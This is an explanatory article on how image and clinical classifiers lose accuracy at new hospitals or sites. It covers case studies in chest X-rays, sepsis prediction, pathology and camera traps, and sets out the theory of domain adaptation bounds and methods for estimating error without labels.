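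Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the researchers noticed only afterwards that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a classifier used only at the hospital where it was trained could gain accuracy by recognising the machine.

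To test whether the networks exploited such differences, the researchers built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every dataset, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 48% |
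| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 34% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 3% |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 65% |

When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. With the most uneven split, it lost 65%. The gap widened mostly because the score at the training hospitals rose by 0.16, while the score in Indiana fell by 0.09. The confidence intervals for Indiana are again wide and overlap, so the experiment is strong evidence that networks use the hospital as a cue but weaker evidence of how much this harms patients elsewhere.

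The natural comparisons are harder to break down because the hospitals differed in both their patients and their labels. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two sites.

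A moderate loss of accuracy can still matter in a clinic. Zech and colleagues set each network's threshold so that it found 95% of the pneumonia cases at each site. The network trained on Mount Sinai data then wrongly flagged 57% of the X-rays without pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 82% at NIH. The network trained on NIH data wrongly flagged 75% at NIH, so harder data explain most of the increase, but radiologists would still have to read the extra X-rays.

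### COVID-19 cases and controls from different collections

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The groups usually took the positive cases from one collection and the negative cases from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

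Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays from a public collection, gathered from websites and figures in scientific publications, with negative X-rays from NIH. Their second drew on two collections from the Valencia region of Spain, one of 1,596 images from patients with COVID-19 at several hospitals and one of 96,270 images from a single hospital. A network trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out X-rays from it but lost half of its predictive performance on the second. The researchers seem to be measuring performance above chance, because halving a perfect AUC would give 0.5, which is chance level, and they go on to discuss what explains the remaining performance. If so, the loss is at about the threshold for a collapse.

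Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the other dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative cases came from the same region, so choosing similar sources was not enough to prevent the drop.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks lost as much performance as complex ones. The labels may also have differed in meaning between the two sources. Published X-rays probably tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish patients had positive laboratory tests and some may have had clear lungs. When the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the gap remained.

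The researchers also swapped the left-right markers in two X-rays, the first from a patient with COVID-19 and the second from a patient without it. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the second patient rose about a millionfold, far more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. This is only one pair, but it shows how strongly a network can respond to a mark unrelated to the lungs.

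Some shortcuts may also work at the new hospital. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, almost as easily in images from other hospitals as in images from its own. If these features are associated with COVID-19 in both datasets, they raise the external score. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease, and that a good result at another hospital does not prove that a classifier relies on signs of disease in the lungs.

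The direction of the X-ray beam can also mislead a classifier when the link between direction and disease changes from one hospital to another. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), earlier work by the same three researchers and a colleague, describes a pneumonia classifier trained to ignore that direction. It outperformed a standard classifier at an outside hospital.

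The way a dataset is assembled appears to affect whether it contains shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the COVID-19 cases in COVIDx, a widely used early dataset made by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The test covered only those kinds of shortcut. DeGrave thought it unlikely that hospitals had widely used the models in his study, according to the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021).

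### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, a tube that lets trapped air out of the chest. The drain is often easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most of the X-rays labelled pneumothorax in its data contain a drain, and that a classifier did far worse on those without one.

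Cases without a drain matter most, because a patient with a drain is already receiving treatment. Zech and colleagues give the example of an emergency department, where a classifier that relies on drains could label new patients healthy because nobody has treated them yet.

Testing at a second hospital might not reveal this fault. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so a classifier that relies on them could still have a high AUC at each new site. It fails on untreated patients, who can be in the same hospital as the treated ones. To find the problem, someone has to mark which patients have drains and then score the classifier separately on those without them.

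*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) linked the drain shortcut to an earlier finding that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently on men and women. The share of patients with drains also differed by sex. The performance gap was statistically significant with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers balanced the presence of drains (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain shortcut caused a large part of the gap, though a non-significant result does not prove that the shortcut caused all of it.

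### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's record, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of them with sepsis.

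The AUC was 0.63. In a commentary on the study, Habib (2021) compares this with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic and University of Colorado Health had reported. The relative loss is 50% from the lower figure, which is exactly the threshold for a collapse, and 61% from the higher. The model detected only 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The definition of sepsis changed along with the hospital. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition and a different time of onset. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team says that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagree about the definition. The loss therefore combines concept shift with any failure to transfer, and comparing the two AUCs is not enough to separate them.

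Michigan's was one of several external evaluations of the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches the developer's best figure.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after each had switched to it. To compare the systems, they chose for each one the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

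| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Epic itself reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so there was practically no loss. The old version, which ran silently at the same hospitals, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. But all four systems had fine-tuned the new model on their own patients, and the researchers say they cannot judge how it would perform without this step. The results therefore support local retraining but are little evidence that the model transfers without it. The alerts may also have inflated the AUC by prompting doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the study's definition of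 sepsis, although sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels.

AUC doesn't show the differences in the second row of the table. A score of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a score of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many patients. Differences among the patients probably also explain part of the variation in AUC. The model did best where more of the sepsis began before or soon after arrival, and earlier research had found such cases easier to predict.

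The AUC depends heavily on what counts as one case. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, and researchers can treat either a whole hospital stay or each separate score as a case. At Emory, the AUC was 0.90 per stay and 0.76 per score when the task was to predict sepsis at any later point in the stay. This difference of 0.14, for the same model at the same hospital, is larger than the drop in AUC at a new hospital for any pneumonia network trained on the natural mix of patients. A developer's AUC and a hospital's AUC are comparable only if both count cases the same way.

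Published tests also may not be typical. Hospitals have less reason to write a paper when a classifier works as promised than when a product used in hundreds of hospitals fails. Some favourable results are published, including the 2026 sepsis study and a test of eye-disease classifiers, cited by Zech and colleagues, with AUCs of 0.889 to 0.983 across outside hospital systems. But hospitals often adopt sepsis models without testing them locally, so some failures probably go unmeasured. The published cases show how large a loss can be, but they cannot be used to calculate how often losses occur.

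### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and stains and scanners differ between laboratories. Many recent classifiers for these slides use a *foundation model*, a large network pretrained on many slides, to turn each image into a list of numbers for a simpler classifier. One might expect pretraining on varied data to remove the traces of individual hospitals.

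De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten publicly available pathology models and found that all of them strongly encoded the medical centre a slide came from. A classifier could predict the centre from the models' output more accurately than it could predict the type of cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises the results, reports that the classifier predicted the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one model.

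De Jong and colleagues also introduced a *robustness index*, which compares how strongly biology and the medical centre influence which images a model represents as similar. A value above 1 means biology has more influence. Virchow2 was the only one of the ten models to score above 1, and it did so narrowly.

Encoding the centre does not by itself cause errors, so De Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of classifiers built on the models. They found that the mistakes were due to images of other classes from the same centre. For example, a slide of one cancer from hospital A might lie closer to a slide of a different cancer from hospital A than to one of the same cancer from hospital B. This finding links the centre signature to actual errors, but it does not directly measure accuracy at a hospital that supplied no training data.

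*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a later comparison by Kömen and colleagues, in which none of 20 foundation models was fully robust. Models pretrained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69). Correcting both the stain colours and the models' output did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres. The problem was still open in July 2026, when *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) described training ten models further to reduce the signature and testing them on slides from 34 medical centres.

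### Animals at new camera locations

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one place, so its photographs all share a background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest to test how well a network identifies animals against backgrounds that were not in its training data.

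They trained an image network on ten locations and tested it there and at nine others. All the locations were in one region, so the species were the same, and the mix of species was similar in the two test sets. Label shift therefore probably explains little of the loss. The table gives the share of animals that the network misidentified.

| | Familiar locations | New locations | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
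| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |
| Cropped, at least one frame in a sequence right | 5.5% | 12.1% | 6.5 points |

Errors more than doubled in every row, but accuracy did not necessarily collapse. For whole images, the relative loss would exceed half only if the most common animal made up more than 37% of the pictures. For cropped images, that share would have to exceed 69%.

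Cropping out most of the background halved the number of points lost, so the surroundings probably account for much of the problem. A network that only had to find the animals, without naming them, transferred better. Its average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds, fell from about 77% to 71%. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers used the network's most confident answer in each sequence of frames.

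Adding more pictures from the same places improved accuracy only a little. When the network trained on a quarter, half and all of the images from each training location, its accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. The researchers estimate that the network needed about 10,000 training examples of a species to reach the same error rate at new locations as it did at familiar ones with 500 examples.

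The scores at familiar locations are somewhat inflated because the researchers trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd ones. This split isolates the effect of location by keeping seasonal changes out of the comparison, but in practice a classifier might do worse at the same site when the season changes.

Photographs from another region can also include species missing from the training data. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, write that new species and new backgrounds sometimes make accuracy fall "catastrophically". They propose using a general animal detector first and then a species classifier trained on a small number of local labels. More recent work on the problem includes *WildIng* (2026), which uses photographs from the African savanna and the American Southwest.

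Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) included tissue slides (Camelyon17) and camera-trap photos (iWildCam) in *WILDS*, a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) gives the standard split of each dataset. In Camelyon17, the training images come from three hospitals, the validation images from a fourth and the test images from a fifth. In iWildCam, the training images come from 243 locations, the validation images from 32 and the test images from 48.

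With a single test hospital, a low score could mean that its slides are harder to read. To check, researchers can replace some training slides with an equal number of labeled slides from the test hospital, train a new classifier, and score both classifiers on the remaining test slides. The difference in their scores estimates the loss from failure to transfer, and harder slides probably explain the rest.

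*Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports that accuracy fell at new hospitals in Camelyon17 but not at new locations in iWildCam, and suggests that training on so many locations may have prevented a loss in iWildCam. Beery and colleagues had seen no benefit from increasing training locations from two to ten, but they expected the gap to narrow with many more. The choice of measure may also have contributed to the iWildCam result, because losses on rare species can have little effect on plain accuracy but would lower macro-F1, the usual measure for that dataset.

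## What theory guarantees about accuracy on new data

Learning theory provides several upper limits on how much accuracy a classifier could lose at a new hospital or camera site. However, each limit either includes a quantity that developers cannot measure without labelled data from that site or rests on assumptions that unlabelled data cannot confirm.

### Total variation distance

A classifier's error rate is the total probability of all the pairs of input and label that it gets wrong. For a fixed classifier, this set of pairs stays the same, so the error rate changes only if the probability of the set changes. The *total variation distance* between a source distribution p and a target distribution q is the largest change in probability for any set A:

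TV(p, q) = max |p(A) − q(A)|

The classifier's errors are one such set, and therefore

target error ≤ source error + TV(p, q)

*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) describes this bound as the simplest in the literature on *domain adaptation*, the study of how to use source data to build classifiers for a different target. Suppose, for example, that a spam filter's only input is whether a message contains a link, and that it labels messages with links as spam.

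| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Link, spam | 45% | 30% |
| Link, ordinary | 5% | 10% |
| No link, spam | 5% | 10% |
| No link, ordinary | 45% | 50% |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the columns, or 15 percentage points. The filter's source error is 10%, so its target error, which is 20%, cannot exceed 25%.

No filter of this kind could lose the full 15 points. To do so, it would have to misclassify every message except spam with a link. But it gives the same answer to all messages without a link, so it must classify either the spam or the ordinary ones among them correctly. The bound is too pessimistic here because it covers every possible set of errors, including sets that no available classifier could produce.

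The change in accuracy is sometimes as large as the bound allows. The classifier that told cows from camels by the ground they stood on fell from 95% to 10% accuracy, a drop of 85 points, and the total variation distance between the two joint distributions of ground and animal is also 85 points. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a fixed classifier's error changes from δ to 1 − δ and the distance equals that change. Therefore, no general bound for fixed classifiers can be tighter if it uses only this distance.

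In practice, the distance is very hard to estimate. Estimating it for joint distributions requires target labels, and even for the inputs alone it is difficult. Two collections of photographs normally have no image in common, so the set of all images in the first collection contains 100% of one sample and 0% of the other. The measured distance is then 1, its maximum, even if both collections came from the same camera on the same day. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) cites earlier proofs that no finite sample is enough for an accurate estimate if the distributions can be arbitrary.

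### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues replaced total variation with a distance that ignores differences the classifiers cannot detect. Let H be the set of classifiers that a training method can choose from, such as all linear classifiers. For any classifier h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(HΔH) + λ

The term ½ d(HΔH) is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between the share of source inputs on which the two classifiers disagree and the share of target inputs on which they disagree. Calculating it requires no labels.

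The term λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is small if one classifier in H could do well on both the source and the target.

The bound follows from comparing h with h*, the classifier whose source and target errors have the lowest sum, λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most ½ d(HΔH) higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus λ plus ½ d(HΔH).

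In the spam example, H has only four filters, because a filter can give either answer to messages with a link and either answer to those without. Links appear in 50% of source messages and 40% of target messages, so ½ d(HΔH) is 10 points. The original filter has the lowest combined error, 10% on the source and 20% on the target, so λ is 30 points. The bound is therefore 10 + 10 + 30 = 50%, compared with a true target error of 20% for this filter and 40% for one that calls every message ordinary. Even if the target were identical to the source, the bound for a filter with 10% error would be 30%, because λ counts the filter's unavoidable errors twice.

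*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an alternative bound based on how much the source and target inputs fail to overlap. The bound is tight when the two distributions are equal.

### Concept shift inside λ

Suppose the source and target have identical inputs but opposite labels. The distance d(HΔH) is then zero, but any classifier that is right on the source is wrong on the target, so λ is 1 and the bound allows any target error. The risk here comes entirely from λ, which a developer cannot calculate from unlabelled data.

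In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed that a popular remedy can create this situation. Many adaptation methods train a network to represent source and target inputs similarly while keeping the source error low. In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) note that researchers often justify these methods as minimising two of the bound's three terms, but not the third, λ.

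In Zhao and colleagues' example, the source inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. The target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies both sets perfectly. A network then adds 1 to every source number and subtracts 1 from every target number. Both sets are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match exactly, but the positive cases are above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target. Every classifier's source and target errors now add up to 100%, so matching the inputs has raised λ, the lowest combined error any single classifier can achieve, from 0 to 1.

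Different class frequencies cause a related problem. If half the source cases and 1% of the target cases are positive, a network whose outputs look the same on both must label the same share of each as positive. Its error rates on source and target then add up to at least 49 percentage points, whatever that share is. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound of this kind. In four experiments with handwritten and street-number digits, they found that target accuracy rose quickly within the first ten training iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving, which is consistent with the bound.

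They also derived a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. This difference is zero under covariate shift, so the bound at least gives concept shift its own term, but measuring that term still requires target labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues write that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ would not need to adapt a source classifier.

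### Why the bound rarely predicts a score

The chest X-ray networks show how loose the bound can be. A network could tell whether an X-ray came from the National Institutes of Health or Mount Sinai with more than 99.9% accuracy. If H includes such a network, ½ d(HΔH) is at least 0.999, and the bound permits a target error of 100%. The pneumonia networks lost between 22% and 28% of their above-chance AUC when tested on X-rays from the other hospital. The images differed in many ways that had little effect on the diagnosis.

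Estimating the distance from a sample adds another term to the bound. With m unlabelled inputs from each source and classifiers of *VC dimension* v, a measure of how flexible they are, the extra term is

4 √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

where δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each type of product. With 5,000 reviews and δ = 0.05, the term comes to about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 420 million reviews of each type.

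The researchers did not intend the bound as a forecast, but they used the reviews to test whether a larger bound at least tended to go with a larger loss of accuracy. They trained a linear classifier to tell two types of product review apart and used its accuracy as an approximate measure of the distance between them. This distance correlated well with the accuracy lost by training on one type and testing on the other. The theory may therefore help a developer choose among several source datasets, at least where λ is small. The researchers judged it to be small for these reviews, in which words such as "excellent" and "waste" mean much the same whether the product is a book or a deep fryer.

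Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds on image classification tasks and found them all vacuous, meaning too loose to rule out anything of interest. Much of the looseness came from the terms that account for limited samples. Combining the bounds with a newer analysis that accounts for the particular training data improved them greatly. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) takes another approach, which uses disagreement with the one classifier being assessed.

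### Weighting the source examples

Under covariate shift, a developer can do better than a worst-case bound. Let r(x) be the probability that a classifier is wrong on input x. This probability is the same in source and target, and only the frequency of each input changes, from p(x) to q(x). Then

target error = Σ q(x) r(x) = Σ p(x) [q(x) / p(x)] r(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the source, with each example weighted by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). A developer who knows the weights can therefore estimate the target error from labelled source examples. This method is called *importance weighting*, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits it to Shimodaira (2000). Developers can also use the weights in training, so that errors count more on inputs that are more common in the target than in the source.

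Suppose a wildlife classifier is wrong on 5% of daytime photographs and 30% of night ones. Daytime photographs make up 90% of the source data and 40% of the target data. The source error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. Dividing each type's target share by its source share gives a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, for daytime photographs and 0.6/0.1, or 6, for night ones. The weighted source error is 0.9 × (0.4/0.9) × 5% + 0.1 × 6 × 30% = 20%, which is the error on the target.

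The method breaks down when the source has almost no examples of a kind of input that is common in the target. If only 0.1% of the source photographs were taken at night, each would have a weight of 600. A held-out set of 10,000 would include about ten of them, and each mistake on one would add 6 points to the estimated error. On average there would be three mistakes, which gives the correct estimate of 20%. But one or five mistakes could easily occur by chance, giving an estimate of 8% or 32%. With no night photographs at all, the weight is infinite and the source data provide no information about 60% of the target, so the true error could be anywhere from 2% to 62%.

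Theorems about importance weighting usually restrict the weights. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) considers two limits, one on the largest weight and a weaker one on the average squared weight. Under the weaker limit, the unweighted methods it studies still approach the right answer as the data grow, but weighting makes better use of the same data.

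A developer also has to estimate the weights. *Multiply Robust Estimation for Local Distribution Shifts with Multiple Domains* (2024) describes this as statistically difficult under covariate shift without further assumptions about the weights' form. Label shift is easier because each class has only one weight. For example, the detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity raised 1,080 alarms in 10,000 cases at the lower rate of disease. If a share s of the cases is positive, the expected share of alarms is 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s). Setting this equal to the observed share, 0.108, gives s = 1%, and the calculation needs no labels from the target data.

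Weighting can also make a classifier much worse if the label probabilities have changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Inputs are positive up to 0.7, negative from 0.7 to 0.9, and positive above 0.9. The classifier labels everything below a single threshold positive and everything above it negative. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of the source.

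All the target inputs lie above 0.9. If their labels are positive, as in the source, the ordinary classifier gets every one wrong, while weighted training moves the threshold to 1 and gets almost all of them right. If their labels are negative, the results reverse. The labelled source data and unlabelled target data are the same in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from them whether weighting will help or hurt.

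### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

The problem of the swapped digits 0 and 1 can arise in any two-class task. If a classifier is 90% accurate on the target data, flipping every target label would reduce its accuracy to 10% without changing the inputs. Any method that uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data must give the same estimate in both cases, so its estimate will be wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of them.

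Covariate shift requires each input to have the same label probabilities in the source and the target, but this constrains only inputs that occur in both. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues put the source inputs at odd-numbered points on a line, all with the label 0, and the target inputs at the even-numbered points between them. Because no input occurs in both, covariate shift holds whether the target labels are all 0 or all 1. With real photographs and sentences, too, an exact target input rarely appears in the source sample.

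They use this construction to prove two impossibility theorems about learning methods that receive any finite number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, but no target labels.

- **Covariate shift and a small λ are not enough.** For any ε above zero, there are a labelled source distribution and a distribution of target inputs that defeat every method. Whatever the method and sample sizes, some labelling of the target satisfies covariate shift and keeps λ at or below ε, yet with probability at least ½ the method's classifier has a target error of at least ½. The theorem requires H to have a certain nested structure, which threshold and linear classifiers have.
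- **Covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough.** The same conclusion holds with d(HΔH), instead of λ, at or below ε. Here H must have a VC dimension much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

The proofs use two opposite labellings of the target that both fit everything the method has seen. A classifier's error rates under the two add up to 1, so an opponent who knows the method can choose the labelling on which the classifier is wrong at least half the time.

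The Ben-David bound implies that learning can succeed when d(HΔH) and λ are both small, even if the covariate shift assumption does not hold. In this worst-case sense, covariate shift, the most common assumption in the field, contributes nothing. Assuming a small λ does help, but nobody can check that assumption without target labels.

These theorems rule out a guarantee from those assumptions alone, but they do not mean that adaptation usually fails. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues write that it works in practice, and real labels seldom alternate between neighbouring points on a line. Stronger assumptions help, but Ben-David and Urner (2012) prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that even under very strong ones, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which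 most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which are usually much cheaper than labelled data.

### Three independent views

Steinhardt and Liang showed that the error can be measured without target labels, even when the target is very different from the source, under one assumption. Each input must split into three parts, or *views*, that are independent of one another once the label is known. For a patient, the views might be a blood test, a scan and a description of symptoms. If the disease is all that links them, how often they point to the same diagnosis depends on how reliable each one is.

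Suppose there are two equally common classes, and three classifiers, one for each view, have the same unknown accuracy a in both classes. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Suppose three two-class classifiers have the same accuracy, a, and make independent errors. If each pair agrees on 68% of the unlabelled target inputs, then a² − a + 0.16 = 0, so a is either 80% or 20%. There are two solutions because swapping the meanings of the two labels turns one accuracy into the other. If we assume the classifiers are better than chance, each is 80% accurate, and a majority vote of the three would be right 89.6% of the time.

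With different accuracies, the third view becomes essential. Write s = 2a − 1 for each classifier, so that s is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect accuracy. For any two classifiers, twice their agreement minus 1 equals the product of their values of s. Suppose classifiers A and B agree on 74% of inputs, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so

s² for A = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

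and A's accuracy is 90% or 10%. With only A and B, the 74% agreement would fit accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 98% and 75%. Steinhardt and Liang note that two views are not enough in general, and they left open whether two could at least provide an upper limit on the error.

Their full method handles any number of classes and uses the classifier's score for each class, not just its final answer. From unlabelled target data, it estimates the average scores for each view and the averages of their products across two and three views. Under conditional independence, these averages give equations for the frequency of each class and the typical scores within it. If every class occurs and the views can distinguish the classes, the solution is unique except for the order of the classes. The method then chooses the match between classes and labels that gives the lowest error, so it underestimates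 the error if the labels have actually been swapped.

The number of examples needed depends on the number of classes and the frequency of the rarest one, but not on the size of the inputs. The method does not assume covariate shift or a particular way of training the classifier, but the classifier must combine its views in a suitable way, for example by adding a separate score from each.

In the experiment with dimmed digits, the method's estimates followed the true error closely. Steinhardt and Liang had built each image to meet their assumption that the views are independent, by combining every third pixel from each of three different pictures of the same digit. The experiment confirms that the method works when the assumption holds, but it doesn't show whether the method works on ordinary images, where neighbouring pixels come from the same pen stroke.

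### When views share their mistakes

Independence often fails because a class has subclasses. For example, people write a 4 in more than one way, and the top of the digit shows which way the writer chose, so it helps to predict the bottom. Steinhardt and Liang show that the method can still work if the views are independent within each subclass, but it then needs additional scores that distinguish the subclasses.

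A shortcut that the classifiers share is more dangerous. The network that identified hospitals could use any one of about 36 of the 49 regions of an X-ray, so three regions of one image are not independent views of a patient's lungs. At a hospital with two makes of X-ray machine, the classifiers for all three regions might respond to the make of machine and agree for that reason.

A small change to the 68% example makes the method's estimate wrong. Suppose each classifier is only 60% accurate. On a random third of the inputs, all three give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time, and on the rest they err independently. Independent classifiers with 60% accuracy agree on 52% of inputs, so the overall agreement is ⅓ × 100% + ⅔ × 52% = 68%. The method would again estimate an accuracy of 80%. With two balanced classes, every combination of the three answers is exactly as common as for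 independent classifiers with 80% accuracy, so no amount of unlabelled data could reveal the error.

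## Predicting the loss from the scores of other models

Other classifiers' results on the same target data can also help predict a loss. Recht and colleagues ran ImageNet classifiers on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set, and found that plotting the new scores against the old ones gave nearly a straight line. *Accuracy on the Line* reports similar lines for many other pairs of source and target data, and researchers now call the pattern "accuracy on the line". Anyone who knows the line can estimate a new classifier's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

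### Fitting a line to two models

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line drawn through percentages fits badly near the top of the scale. Researchers therefore usually plot the *probit* of each accuracy a:

probit(a) = Φ⁻¹(a)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Accuracies of 50%, 84.1%, 97.7% and 99.9% have probits of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the step from 97.7% to 99.9% is as long on this scale as the step from 50% to 84.1%.

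Suppose the source and target accuracies of models A and B are known, but only the source accuracy of model C.

| | Source accuracy | Source probit | Target accuracy | Target probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84.1% | 1.0 | 57.9% | 0.2 |
| Model B | 93.3% | 1.5 | 72.6% | 0.6 |
| Model C | 97.7% | 2.0 | ? | ? |

From A to B, the source probit rises by 0.5 and the target probit by 0.4, so the slope is 0.8 and the line is

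target probit = 0.8 × source probit − 0.6

For model C this gives 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.0, or a target accuracy of 84.1%. A line through the untransformed percentages would give 79.6%, and only about 83% even for a model with perfect source accuracy.

The prediction depends on labelled target data, because someone had to measure the target accuracy of A and B. If they used a separate sample of 100 examples for each model, sampling error alone would give C a 95% range of about 66% to 94%. Running C itself on 100 labelled examples would give a narrower range, roughly 77% to 91%. The line is therefore most useful to someone who knows the other models' scores but can't run the new model on the same data, perhaps because a hospital cannot share its records. (A related method replaces the labels with a count of how often models agree.)

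### How closely models follow the line

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. These included seven natural shifts, which use unmodified images, and many artificial ones, such as added noise or simulated fog. The researchers fitted lines to the accuracies of the 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training, after applying the logit, a transform much like the probit.

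Taori and colleagues measured the fit by r², the share of the variation in target scores that the line accounts for. It was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions. For two sets of video frames, it was 0.95 and 0.83. They attribute the weakest fit mainly to categories that match ImageNet's poorly.

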